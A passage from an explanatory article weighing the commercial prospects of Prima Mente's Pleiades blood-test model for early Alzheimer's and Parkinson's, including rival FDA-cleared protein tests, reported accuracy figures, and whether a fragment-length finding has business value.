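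A new blood test would also have competition. *FDA clears 2 new Alzheimer's blood tests* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that American regulators have cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's, two of them in August. All four measure proteins. Prima Mente may do better by adding to these tests than by replacing them. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success by itself and 97% when combined with protein measurements. Those figures are for the full model, which the company is testing at 15 sites in Britain.

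If that study goes well, Prima Mente could sell a test based on Pleiades without knowing why it works. The discovery about fragment length would make or save the company money only if it led to a cheaper test or a drug, or spared the laboratory some failed experiments. If fragment length turns out to reflect how clinics handled the blood, the experiments on it will have added to the cost of studying how the model works inside.
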